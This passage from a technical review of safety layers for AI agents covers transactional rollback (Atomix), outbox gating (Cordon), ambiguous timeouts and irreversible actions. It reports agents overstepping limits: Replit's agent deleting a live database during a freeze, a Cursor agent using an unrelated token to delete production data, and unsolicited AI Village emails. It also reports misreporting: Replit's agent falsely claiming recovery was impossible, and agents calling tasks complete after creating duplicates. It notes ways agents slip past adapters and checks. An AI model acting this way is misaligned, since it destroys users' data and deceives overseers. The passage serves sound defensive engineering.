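The method doesn't work when a step has no useful compensating step. Suppose *T*₂ emails Dana that her visit is confirmed, and *T*₃, which books her hotel, fails. *C*₂ can only be another email, and Dana may already have bought a train ticket. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested a task that fails, so its email should never go out. With saga-style recovery, the email went out in 400 of 500 trials.

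### How Atomix handles a booking

Atomix is a runtime that sits between agents and their tools. For each tool, a programmer writes an adapter, about 17 lines on average, that specifies the resources a call touches, the type of its effect and, where possible, how to cancel that effect.

In the paper's example, an agent reserves a hotel, a flight and a rental car for a holiday and then emails a confirmation. The four actions form one transaction. The reservations run as soon as the agent requests them, and the agent receives the providers' real confirmations. When it calls the mail tool, the adapter holds the email and reports it to the agent as queued.

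Once every call has returned, the orchestrator, the software that runs the agents, seals the transaction so that nothing else can join it. If a late call tries to join, Atomix aborts the transaction. Otherwise, Atomix checks that all earlier work on the same bookings has finished. If it has, Atomix commits the transaction by sending the email and treating the reservations as final.

If the car company has no cars left, Atomix cancels the flight and the hotel and discards the email, which nobody has seen. It cancels dependent bookings before the ones they rely on, so it would cancel an airport transfer before the flight it was meant to meet.

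Atomix's effect types determine when an action runs, unlike the classes R0 to R4, which determine when an agent needs approval.

| Effect type | Example | When the agent calls the tool | On commit | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Refundable booking | Runs at once | Becomes final | Atomix runs the cancellation |
| Bufferable | Write to a local file | Waits | Runs | Atomix discards it |
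| Irreversible | Email, bank transfer | Waits | Runs | Atomix discards it |

An optional fourth type covers calls to services that recognise a repeated request by its key, as some payment services do. These calls also run immediately.

### The commit rule

A transaction whose own calls have all succeeded may still be unsafe to commit, because another agent may be changing the same booking. Atomix therefore gives transactions numbers in order. The number of transaction *T* is *e*(*T*), and each resource *r* has a marker called its frontier. The orchestrator raises the frontier of *r* to a number only when every transaction with a lower number that touched *r* has either committed or aborted. *T* may commit when

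frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*), for every resource *r* that *T* read or changed.

Suppose transaction 7 is moving the hotel booking from Monday to Tuesday. Transaction 9 has read the hotel and flight bookings and is ready to email the itinerary. The flight's frontier is 9, but the hotel's is still 7, so the email waits. When transaction 7 ends, the orchestrator raises the hotel's frontier to 9, which satisfies the rule.

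The itinerary still shows Monday, though. Atomix also records which version of each resource a transaction has read, so it detects that the hotel booking has changed since transaction 9 read it. It aborts the transaction, discards the email and lets the agent try again with the new date.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with four simulated agents working on the same shop orders. Some agents cancelled an order while others changed its address. Without transactions, the agents made about five conflicting changes per run. Locking an order during each call hardly helped, because an agent releases the lock while it plans its next step. Atomix had no conflicts in 100 runs.

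The rule depends on the orchestrator's markers being correct. In a test on one resource, raising the frontier too early let all 200 transactions commit out of order, and never raising it blocked all 200.

### Results with injected faults

For the main recovery test, the researchers used the retail tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or an error returned after the action had already happened. A clean success meant finishing the task without leftover effects or duplicates.

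Atomix achieved this in 57% of 30 tasks. Checkpoint replay, which restores the workflow's saved state and runs the calls again, achieved it in 53%, a difference of one task and a statistical tie. The other six alternatives achieved it in 0 to 7% of tasks.

These numbers are rough. Atomix scored 60% on ten tasks with no faults but 73% on 30 tasks with a 10% fault rate, although faults presumably don't improve performance. The researchers also compared Atomix with their own versions of the alternative methods, not with commercial products.

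Atomix helped much less when faults came in bursts. With independent faults at the 10% rate, Atomix scored 73% and an agent with no protection scored 27%. When the faults came in bursts of three, at a similar average rate, the scores were 67% and 60%. Real outages often come in bursts, so operators would probably see a smaller gain than the main test showed.

The difference between Atomix and checkpoint replay is clearer with email. In the 500 trials where the message should not have been sent, checkpoint replay released 200 messages and Atomix released none. Atomix also released all 500 messages in a matching set of valid sends, so it wasn't simply blocking all email. Two older methods also released no invalid emails, but only after the researchers wrote more code specifically for the mail tool.

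### Wrong labels and ways around the adapter

When the researchers deliberately labelled the email as something other than irreversible, 300 of the 500 invalid messages got out. In another test, adapters that named too few resources allowed conflicts in 66 of 200 trials. Naming too many caused no conflicts, so it is the safer choice when a programmer is unsure, although it would make agents wait for each other unnecessarily.

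The disagreements between Waghmare and Sufi's draft labels and the tools' own hints show that correct labels are hard to get. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined the hints of 98,291 tools on servers listed in the official MCP registry. A single publisher supplied 45% of these tools, all with every hint filled in. Of the remaining tools, 47% had no hints.

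Even a complete set of hints leaves out most of what a runtime like Atomix needs. Hints can mark a call as safe to repeat, but they don't cover how to cancel the call, whether the service can hold the action for later, or how to check whether it happened. Programmers have to work this out for each tool. A service may also have safeguards that aren't in its hints, and a runtime that relies on the hints can't use those safeguards.

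Atomix also controls only calls that go through its adapters. An agent with command-line access could send email with an ordinary mail program. Unless the command-line adapter recognises this as an email, the message is sent immediately, however the mail tool is labelled.

Atomix also does not judge whether a transaction makes sense. It committed all 22 test transactions with invalid content, but none of them with an added check that inspects each transaction first. Somebody has to write that check, and for an office agent it would have to take the whole task into account.

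### Cordon: checking the whole task before release

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime built around such a check. In the paper's example, an agent has to find out why an online service failed. It reads logs that contain a secret access key, summarises them, writes a note about the repair and prepares a message for the team's chat channel. Each step looks normal, but the message may reveal the key.

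Cordon runs the agent's file changes in what it calls shadow state, a private version of the workspace. The agent can read its own changes there while the real files stay as they were. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. As the task proceeds, the runtime also records which result came from which, and here the record would show

log → summary → chat message.

At the end, Cordon checks the file changes, the outbox and this record together against the user's request, the agent's authority and the operator's policy. If everything passes, it copies the changes to the real workspace and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards the changes and cancels the messages, or holds an action until a person approves it.

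The record lets Cordon stop the chat message even if the summary contains only a reworded or encoded version of the key, which an output filter searching for the exact key would miss. However, a strict rule against sending anything derived from the log to an unapproved channel would also block summaries that reveal nothing secret, which is most of them.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky workflows. An unprotected agent carried out the harmful action in all 45. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other five only after the damage. Cordon caught all 45 in time. In one case, a routine-looking helper command added a line to a file that controls remote logins. Cordon ran the command in shadow state, detected which file it had changed and blocked the change.

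The perfect score calls for some caution. Chen and colleagues built the workflows themselves, around the kinds of risk Cordon was designed to catch: those that show up only across several steps or in a command's side effects. They also compared Cordon with adaptations of other defences, not the original products.

All 45 workflows were risky, so they can't be used to measure how often Cordon holds up legitimate work. On subsets of two ordinary benchmarks, agents completed about as many tasks with Cordon as without it (90.0% against 87.5% on τ-bench, and 100% both times on Terminal-Bench). That is encouraging, but completion rates don't measure how many questions a user would have to answer. Cordon asked for approval 45 times in a timing test on the risky workflows, and the tester's policy approved every request, so some of Cordon's protection depends on a person giving the right answer.

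Like Atomix, Cordon misses the actions of tools that bypass it. It also can't always determine what happened to a message if the computer crashes during release. It resends the message only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed, and otherwise marks the case for review.

### When a payment may or may not have gone through

This uncertainty can also arise without a crash. Suppose an agent asks a bank to pay an invoice, and the request times out. The bank may never have received the request, it may have made the payment but its reply was lost, or the request may still be on its way. The agent sees the same timeout in every case.

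Trofimov and Novikov point out that each obvious reaction can go wrong. If the agent sends the payment again, the supplier may get paid twice. If it assumes the payment succeeded, the invoice may remain unpaid. If it requests a refund to be safe, it may get money back for a payment that never happened. Waiting avoids these errors but leaves the task unfinished.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested what agents do in this situation, using nine recent models on simulated services for billing, email, support tickets and similar work. The agents had instructions to make every action happen exactly once, and the study compared their actions with a hidden record of what really happened.

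When the action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the leading models duplicated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before trying again. Weaker models did so in 18%. When the request was still on its way, the leading models checked, found nothing, tried again and created a duplicate in 56% of runs. When the network itself delivered a request twice, duplicates occurred in 74% of runs. The agent received an ordinary success message in that case, so it had no reason to suspect a problem.

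Better models can't fully solve the problem of the delayed request, and Li's proof of this is short. Compare a request that is lost for good with one that arrives after a delay δ. Until it arrives, the agent sees exactly the same thing in both cases. If the agent always completes the task within a time *T* when the request is lost, it must send a second request by then. It will do the same when the first request is merely late. Let λ be the time before a completed payment shows up in the account. Whenever

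δ > *T* + λ,

the payment happens twice, however carefully the agent checks. If the bank promised that no request could take effect after a time Δ, the agent could wait for Δ + λ and then look. None of the services in the test made such a promise, and Li notes that few real ones do.

Unique keys avoid the dilemma by letting a bank recognise a repeated request, even if the first one arrives an hour late. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, agents used one in 98% of runs and the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. In the remaining cases, the agent had left the key off its first request or changed it for the second. When software attached the keys instead, the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once rose to 99%.

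The operator can add that software, but the key works only if the service accepts it. Users also can't rely on the agent to tell them about a duplicate, because the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced one.

### Keeping uncertain money out of the budget

A single timeout can cause agents that share a budget to overspend it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows two payments, one each for agents A and B. B makes its payment. A's request times out, so the software assumes that it failed and returns A's allowance to the shared budget. B uses that allowance for a second payment, and then A's original payment goes through, which makes three payments when the user allowed two.

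Zhu and Wang's remedy is to keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is reliable proof of what happened. In their accounting, the parts of the budget must always satisfy

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued.

After A's timeout, one of the two payments the user issued is committed and the other is quarantined. None is available, so B can't pay again. If the bank later proves that A's payment never happened, the software can release the quarantined amount. If no proof ever comes, the software can write that amount off but can't reuse it. The user may then lose the use of money that nobody spent, but that is easier to fix than a third payment.

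### Choosing what to do next

An agent that doesn't know whether an action took effect can query the service, wait, retry with the same idempotency key, work on another part of the task, compensate, or hand the matter to a person. The right choice depends on the service. For example, the key may expire, and retrying after that could make the same payment twice.

In *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether a planning program could help a model choose an action. The program keeps a list of everything that might have happened, removes possibilities that new evidence rules out, and recommends an action. A separate check blocks any action that would break a safety rule in even one remaining possibility. A task counts as complete only if it is complete in all of them.

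Two small language models completed 30 of 58 test cases with the planner's advice, compared with 9 when they saw only the evidence. The safety check was in place both times, so the difference is in how much work the models finished. When programs rather than models made the decisions, a fixed set of rules and the planner each completed 28 of 37 cases. Models seem to benefit from being told the next step, but there is no sign yet that the advice must come from elaborate planning.

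These were synthetic tasks that Zhu and colleagues wrote. The planner also started with a complete list of the ways each service might behave, including possible delays. Real services rarely provide such a list. Sometimes there is no safe way to finish a task, and the correct result is to hand it to a person.

### When the task needs an answer to a held message

Holding a message until the task is finished doesn't work if the task can't finish without a reply. Suppose an agent has to agree on a date with Dana before booking her hotel. If the agent holds its email until it has booked the hotel, Dana never receives the question and the agent never learns the date. Trofimov and Novikov describe the same problem in negotiations, where an agent can learn how the other side reacts to an offer only by making it.

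The operator can put the question to Dana in a separate transaction that commits first, so the email goes out without waiting for the rest of the task. Mohammadi and colleagues let the programmer decide the size of a transaction, but suggest that it cover one phase of the agent's work rather than an entire long workflow. If a later step fails, the email has already been sent and can't be recalled. This is acceptable when the email asks about dates, but less so when it contains a binding offer.

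Sometimes the agent can get the information without committing to anything. In another of Trofimov and Novikov's examples, an agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel in parallel to save time. Both bookings succeed, and together they exceed the budget by €100. The agent cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. Two price quotes would have revealed the problem before the agent spent any money. A temporary hold on the seat, if the airline offers one, would also have kept the price while the agent checked the hotel.

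### When compensation fails

A cancellation is a tool call, so it can fail like any other. The hotel's website may be down, the free cancellation period may have ended an hour ago, or the request may time out. After a timeout, the agent doesn't know whether it still has a room, and it faces the same choices as with an uncertain payment.

Atomix can't make a failed cancellation succeed, but it marks the outcome as unresolved and passes it to the operator. In a test with 600 transactions, Mohammadi and colleagues made cancellations fail at a rate of 30%. 557 transactions ended cleanly, and Atomix correctly marked the other 43 as unresolved. In a separate run without this marking, the system wrongly reported 36 transactions as clean. An operator would have had no reason to check them, so a hotel room that was never cancelled, for example, could have kept adding charges each night.

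Releasing held actions can also fail partway. Suppose a transaction holds an order to a supplier and a transfer to a shipping company. At commit, Atomix releases the order, but the transfer keeps failing. Atomix can't take the order back or force the transfer through, so it stops and records which action went out.

Trofimov and Novikov explain that no software on the agent's side can rule this out. Both companies' systems would have to support a preparation step before either action runs, in which each system guarantees that it will carry out its own. Databases can do this among themselves, but email servers and most web services don't offer it. An operator can at least put first the action that is most likely to fail or easiest to compensate.

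### When others act before the cancellation

Atomix makes reservations immediately, so the hotel sees the booking before the task commits. If Atomix cancels it an hour later, the records look right again, but the hotel may have turned away another guest in the meantime. Databases have a similar problem. Korth, Levy and Silberschatz (1990), in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, call a transaction "externalized" once another transaction has read its updates. Compensation is meant for this case because it offsets the first transaction without undoing every transaction that read from it.

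The runtime can prevent some of the harm among an operator's own agents. Trofimov and Novikov describe two agents that try alternative plans for a meeting. One reserves a room, and the other sends out invitations that name it. The software then chooses the second agent's plan and cancels everything the first one did, including the reservation. Every cancellation worked, but the invitations now name a room that is no longer reserved. A runtime can prevent this by tracking which actions rely on which and holding the invitations until the reservation is final. Atomix does this for actions that pass through it.

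Rollback can't undo the reactions of people and companies outside the system. If a supplier receives an order and starts buying materials, withdrawing the order doesn't return the materials. None of the six agent systems that Trofimov and Novikov compared, including Atomix and Cordon, controls such reactions. The remaining option is to withhold the order from the supplier until the task is certain to go ahead. Delaying an order by a few minutes usually does little harm, but a hotel room or a cheap flight may be gone by then.

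## Actions that cannot be undone

Cancelling a mistaken order doesn't fully undo it once the supplier has started work, and some actions can't be corrected at all. Actions become final for different reasons, and the reason determines which protection can still help.

### Why an action becomes final

A disclosure can't be undone, because nobody can make a reader forget it. Waghmare and Sufi's rules class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. A backup can move a private file edit into a more reversible class, but not a disclosure.

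Someone else may also have relied on the action. If Dana buys a train ticket because of a mistaken invitation, the operator could reimburse her, but compensating everyone gets harder as more people make plans based on the mistake.

Destroying the only copy of something is final for a simpler reason, and a second copy kept elsewhere prevents it.

A passing deadline can make an action irreversible even when no data is lost. Suppose an agent mistakenly withdraws a bid for a contract two minutes before bidding closes. The document still exists and the agent could resubmit it in seconds, but the buyer won't accept it after the deadline.

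Finally, an action may cause physical harm. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of harm caused by an agent that operates a robot. It suggests preventing such actions altogether or finding another remedy, such as compensation.

### Finality depends on the deployment

More than a fifth of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's registry are labelled irreversible, but whether an action can be undone depends on the circumstances as well as the tool. Even with a backup, a deletion is final if nobody with access to the backup is available in time, or if the backup expires before anyone notices the loss. A missing record can also make an action impossible to undo. Ding and colleagues point out that software has to record what a reversal will need at the moment it acts. For a payment, that might be the transaction number.

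People can also be wrong about which actions can be undone. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Replit also hosts the apps its users build. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent deleted the live database after nine days of work. The database held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters.

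The agent then falsely told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that recovery was impossible. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin reported that Replit's rollback worked. Fortune (2025) says he recovered the data manually, which may only mean that he started the rollback himself. Replit's documentation, quoted in The Stack, said that a rollback includes database changes, but SaaStr notes that the agent had no access to that documentation.

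The data survived because Replit's checkpoints included the database. It was nearly lost anyway, because Lemkin first got his information about recovery from the agent that had made the mistake. After an incident like this, it is safer to check the provider's documentation or ask its staff.

Replit then separated the development database from the live one. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the live database. However, when a user publishes the app, Replit also applies structural changes, including table deletions, from the development database to the live one, so an agent's mistake can still reach live data if the user publishes without noticing it.

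### The same deletion with and without an undo

When a customer deleted a volume (the storage that holds a database) on the website of Railway, another hosting company, Railway waited 48 hours before carrying out the deletion, and the customer could cancel it during that time. Railway deleted the volume immediately if a program made the same request through its API.

On 13 April 2026, a Railway customer who was not using an agent deleted the wrong one of two volumes through the API and asked for help on Railway's forum. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent (antjanlaban, *Postgress volume lost*).

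Eleven days later, an agent made the same API call. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes what happened to his company, PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it found a credential mismatch. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, and it found an access token in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The volume turned out to hold the live database.

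The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The most recent copy Crane could recover was three months old. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could restore the rest.

PocketOS got all its data back, Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer and presumably restored the data from these. Abdelwahab says the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

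An employee had called this kind of deletion permanent, but less than a month later it was recoverable for a customer whose case had drawn wide attention. The difference may have been effort rather than technology. Zhai and colleagues count an action as irreversible if compensating for it is prohibitively expensive, so whether an action is irreversible depends on who is paying to compensate for it and how much they care.

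The recovery also came too late to prevent some of the harm. The deletion happened on a Friday, and the backup wasn't restored until the following week. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payments, calendars and emails.

### Emails that nobody wanted

AI Village is an experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives agents computers, email accounts and broad goals. On Christmas Day 2025, the goal was to do random acts of kindness. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs one agent's actions from the project's logs. The agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.5, found the email address of Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, in a public code record and sent him six paragraphs of thanks. According to its log,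 it had already written to two other well-known programmers that morning.

Pike replied publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he was so angry. The email destroyed no data and revealed no secrets, so there was nothing to restore. An apology might have helped, but it would have required sending him another unsolicited email.

AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports a similar episode from earlier that year. Within two weeks, AI Village agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and game journalists. Most of the emails contained errors, but the damage was limited because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

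### Can simulation stand in for rollback?

When an action cannot be rolled back, a safety layer can instead predict its result and block it if the prediction looks bad. The protection depends on both the quality of the predictions and the number of irreversible actions the agent takes.

Suppose an agent proposes *n* final actions, a fraction *p* of them is harmful, and the gate has a recall of *r*. Each action then has a probability of *p*(1 − *r*) of being harmful and getting through. If the actions are independent, the chance that at least one harmful action gets through is

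1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *r*))^*n*.

The table uses an invented harm rate of one action in 1,000 (*p* = 0.001).

| Gate | 100 final actions | 1,000 final actions | 10,000 final actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Recall of 90% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Recall of 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

An office agent that sends 20 emails a day sends 1,000 in ten working weeks. If a gate catches 90% of harmful emails, the chance that at least one gets through in that time would be about 10%. DreamGuard, the predictive guardrail described earlier, caught 77% of unsafe runs on AgentDojo. If a gate caught the same share of harmful single final actions, the chance would be about 21%.

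Real errors aren't independent, because a gate that misjudges one kind of email will probably misjudge it every time. For the same average recall, this clustering lowers the chance of any miss, but the expected number of misses stays at *np*(1 − *r*), or 0.1 in the middle case. An attacker raises that number by looking for harmful actions that the gate lets through, which increases *p* and lowers *r*.

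Rollback works differently because it gives people another chance after the gate has failed. If they can fully undo a share *u* of the harmful actions that get through, the rate of lasting harm drops to

*p*(1 − *r*)(1 − *u*).

With *u* = 0.9, the 9.5% in the table falls to about 1%. For actions that cannot be undone, *u* is zero, so the gate needs 99% recall instead of 90% to give the same protection. Simulation can replace rollback only if it reaches that recall, and none of the predictive gates described earlier has been shown to do so on realistic office work.

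Better models would help, but they can't predict from information they don't have. In the PocketOS case, the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A world model that read the same context could easily have made the same prediction. A preview from Railway might have corrected the error, since its records presumably showed which service used the volume.

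The operator cannot query any system for other hidden facts, such as what Dana already knows about her competitors' prices or whether a supplier will start on an order within the hour.

People's reactions are even harder to predict. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, wrote that reactions to the Christmas emails were more negative than the team would have predicted. A world model might have made a better prediction. But nobody can test such a prediction in a copy of the environment, because the copy can't reproduce Pike, and the model's predictions become less reliable when the harm comes several steps later.

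Checking whether an action can be undone may be easier than predicting whether it will cause harm. In classical planning, an action is reversible if some sequence of actions can restore the state that preceded it. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that derives such a sequence before a tool call runs, using a formal description of how the tools and their objects relate. A reviewer can then inspect the sequence before approving the call. With a correct description of Railway's API, this method could have flagged the deletion without information about what was on the volume. It could still fail if the description contained errors, for example if it omitted that Git's usual undo command doesn't fully work during a merge.

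### Reset policies and reachability penalties

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from rewards, worked on this problem before LLM agents existed. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) wanted robots to practise without a person putting everything back after each attempt. Their method trains two policies, or ways of choosing actions. The forward policy learns the task, and the reset policy learns to return to the starting state.

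The method also learns a value function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates how well the reset policy would do after the robot takes action *a* in state *s*. If the value is too low, the robot abandons the attempt before it enters a state it can't get back from. With this check, the robot needed far fewer manual resets in the experiments and took fewer actions that led to irreversible states, though it still took some.

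Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, instead make the agent pay for closing off possibilities. They measure how easily an agent can get from state *x* to state *s* by

*R*(*x*; *s*) = max over π of E[γ^*N*],

where *N* is the number of steps that policy π takes to get there, E is the average over chance events, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a state that the agent can certainly reach in three steps scores 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and a state it can never reach scores 0.

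The penalty compares the agent's new state *x* with a baseline *b*, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing at that step:

penalty = average over all *s* of max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0).

The agent incurs a penalty for deleting the only copy of a file, but not for losing the chance to catch a noon train, because the train leaves whether or not the agent acts.

Neither method transfers directly to an agent with open-ended tools. A reset policy must be learned through practice, and an office agent can't practise recalling emails sent to real clients. The reachability penalty needs a list of states and a way to work out which states can be reached from each one. An office has no such list, and the agent can't observe states such as what a client knows.

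The penalty also discourages irreversible actions that the user wants. If the task is to show Dana a finished report, sending it makes it impossible to return to the state in which she hasn't seen it. Designers can reduce the penalty's weight so that the agent still sends the report, but then a harmful irreversible action also becomes worthwhile if its reward is large enough. Distinguishing wanted actions from harmful ones requires information about what the user wants, which reachability doesn't measure.

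### What operators can do instead

The most reliable option is to withhold the capability, as Replit did with its live database, but a person then has to do that part of the work. It can also be hard to withhold a capability completely. Willison first thought that AI Village should disable the agents' email accounts instead of instructing them not to send unsolicited messages, but then realised that an agent with an unrestricted browser could register a free account elsewhere. Disabling email would therefore also require egress control.

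Acting in smaller steps reduces the damage from a mistake and may reveal it early. An agent with 300 charities to contact could email five and wait for replies. Small batches work best for catching common problems. If one recipient in 20 objects, five emails have a 23% chance of producing at least one objection, while 30 emails have a 79% chance. Waiting also slows the task, and smaller steps don't help when a single email does the damage.

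A delay window makes an irreversible action cancellable for a while, as the queue described earlier does for email. In its changelog of 1 May 2026, Railway (2026) announced that volume deletions through the API would now also wait 48 hours. The drawback is that data people want deleted remains for two more days. Some actions, such as a bid close to its deadline, also lose their value if delayed.

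A recovery window helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the loss, but if data is deleted on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour window closes on Sunday afternoon, when many offices are empty. Railway emails a restoration link after a deletion through its website, which makes somebody more likely to notice. The operator should also make sure the agent can't shorten the window or delete the email.

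The recovery also has to work. In *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, a Railway customer describes attaching a deleted volume to a service before its recovery window closed. The volume's status was "Ready", but the customer couldn't read the files. The volume held only development data, so the failure was fairly harmless.

When an agent has to act promptly and the action can't be undone, the operator can require human confirmation. *Parallax* (2026), a proposed security design for agents, saves a copy of local state before destructive actions and recommends human approval for irreversible actions on outside systems. Crane wants a confirmation step that the agent can't complete itself, such as a reply to a text message.

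Confirmation works badly if there are too many requests, because people soon approve them without reading. Requiring it only for high-severity actions reduces the number of requests but also catches fewer attacks. In Waghmare and Sufi's replay of recorded runs, this policy would have produced 1,087 requests in 1,209 harmless runs, which is a little over half as many as their full gate but still almost one per run. It would have stopped only 9 of the 29 attack actions that the full gate caught.

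### Shared rollback and who pays for it

An operator can't make another company's system reversible, but companies can agree to support undoing agents' actions. Chan and colleagues propose shared rollback infrastructure that would include mechanisms for voiding an agent's actions and a standard way to request this. Banks already void fraudulent payments, and social media companies take down posts. A common system would cover more kinds of action and could handle the much larger number of requests that would follow if attackers often hijacked agents.

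It could also make some new agreements possible. For example, two users could let their agents trade on the condition that the deal is reversed if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Such an agreement turns a final action into a restorable or compensable one.

They overstate what a standard undo process could address by including the theft of sensitive information. Such a process could revoke a stolen password, but it couldn't make a stolen salary list secret again. They also suggest that the administrators of a message channel could unsend a self-copying prompt injection, but that would protect only the agents that hadn't read it yet.

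Merchants have reason to resist reversals, because they can't predict demand if customers' agents reverse orders at varying rates, and because checking reversal requests takes work. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could step in where the benefits are large enough, as US law does by letting consumers dispute fraudulent card payments.

They also warn of moral hazard, where people take less care because someone else bears the loss. If undoing mistakes is free, users have less reason to watch their agents, and developers have less reason to build good oversight. They propose insurance terms under which users get rollbacks only if they pay premiums, deductibles or a share of each loss.

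Sharing the loss from an agent's mistakes gives users a reason to check its orders. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking costs a user €50 a month and prevents €200 in losses. A user who bears the whole loss will check. If the rollback service covers everything, checking saves the user nothing, so the user doesn't check and the service pays the €200. If the user pays 30% of each loss, checking saves the user €60, which is more than the €50 it costs.

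Liability and insurance can also cover damage from actions that can't be rolled back, although money can't make leaked information secret again. In the middle case of the earlier table, an average of 0.1 harmful actions per 1,000 get through. If each causes €50,000 of damage, an insurer has to charge at least €5,000 per 1,000 actions to break even. To set a real premium, the insurer would need to know the harm rate and the gate's recall, and the published tests don't measure either for ordinary office use.

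### Does a reliable undo justify more autonomy?

The case for relying on rollback is strong when actions stay within the operator's own systems. *Parallax* argues that every check before an action will sometimes fail, so a system needs a way to repair the damage. If the repair is dependable, asking people to approve each file edit takes attention they could give to payments and emails. Waghmare and Sufi suggest letting an agent carry out a restorable action and tell the user afterwards.

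They nevertheless argue that having an undo command is not enough to justify autonomy. The operator also needs to meet the three requirements for exact restoration, have a tested recovery procedure, and protect work other people have done since the action. One of these can easily be missing. Railway's website could reliably undo deletions, but the agent used the API, which had no undo.

Recovery can also come too late, as it did for the car rental firms, and it does not extend to other companies' systems. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) compares several recent recovery systems and finds that none removes the need to reconcile effects already released to outside services.

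The moral hazard argument is harder to weigh, because nobody seems to have measured whether people supervise agents less when they can undo mistakes. They probably do, given how readily they approve prompts. Undo is partly meant to reduce supervision of the actions it covers, but the danger is that users also become careless about the actions it doesn't cover.

It therefore makes sense to let an agent act without approval only for particular actions, and only after someone has practised undoing them on a copy of the data. An agent with a tested backup of the project folder could edit and delete drafts there without asking, but it would still need approval to email Dana, because the backup can't undo a sent email.

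## How the components work together

Many tasks combine actions that a backup can undo with some that it can't. Suppose an online shop asks its agent to delete the accounts of inactive customers and tell those customers by email. The shop has 40,000 customers and counts anyone who hasn't logged in for two years as inactive.

### One task from start to finish

The table follows this task through a full safety layer, with invented numbers.

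| Component | Information available | Action and result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent's credentials and approved destinations | Gives access to the customer database and the mail tool, and forces every call through the other components |
| Intent check | The request and the proposed query | Confirms that the user may delete accounts and that the query fits the request |
| Simulation | The query and a copy of the database | Lists the 1,200 accounts that would go, with any open orders |
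| Intent check, second time | The request and the list | Approves the deletion of exactly these accounts |
| Rollback | The approved list | Saves the accounts and everything linked to them |
| Monitor | The log and the shop's live systems | Looks for failed logins and other trouble while the deletion runs in batches of 100 |
| Outbox | The emails and any alarms | Holds the emails for a day, then releases them if there was no alarm |

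The intent check runs twice because the query alone doesn't show which accounts would be deleted. The first check can reject a user who isn't allowed to delete customer accounts, which saves running the simulation. The second check, after the simulation, can test whether the selected customers are in fact "inactive", as the request specified.

### The same task with a wrong filter

Suppose the shop records logins from its website and its phone app in separate columns, and the agent's query reads only the website column. The query selects 2,000 accounts, 800 of which belong to customers who use the app regularly.

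The sandbox allows the query, since deleting accounts is the task. The first intent check also passes it, because the query selects accounts with no login in two years. The simulation then lists 2,000 accounts, 310 of which have unshipped orders. The second intent check flags those 310 as inconsistent with "inactive" and returns the list to the user, who recognises the app customers.

Catching the mistake takes both components, because the simulation shows the unshipped orders and the intent check supplies the standard for judging them.

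| Missing component | What happens | Remaining harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | The second intent check stops the deletion | None |
| Sandbox | The same, unless the agent finds another credential and bypasses the checks | None, or 2,000 lost accounts |
| Simulation | The intent check has only the query and approves it; the monitor stops the deletion after some failed logins | Some app customers can't log in until the rollback |
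| Intent check | Nothing compares the list with the request; the monitor stops the deletion | The same |
| Monitor, rollback or outbox | The second intent check stops the deletion | None |

Three components look dispensable in the last row only because an earlier one worked. If none of the 800 customers had an open order, the list would look normal and the intent check would approve it. The monitor, rollback and outbox together could still limit the harm to a short loss of access. Without the monitor, the day might pass without an alarm, and all 800 customers would receive an email about an account they were still using. Without rollback, the accounts deleted before the alarm would be lost. Without the outbox, customers in the first batches would have received their emails before the alarm.

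Removing one component at a time can understate each component's value, because another may cover for the missing one. A fair test also has to remove components in pairs or make the earlier ones fail on purpose.

### SafeHarness: one alarm tightens the other checks

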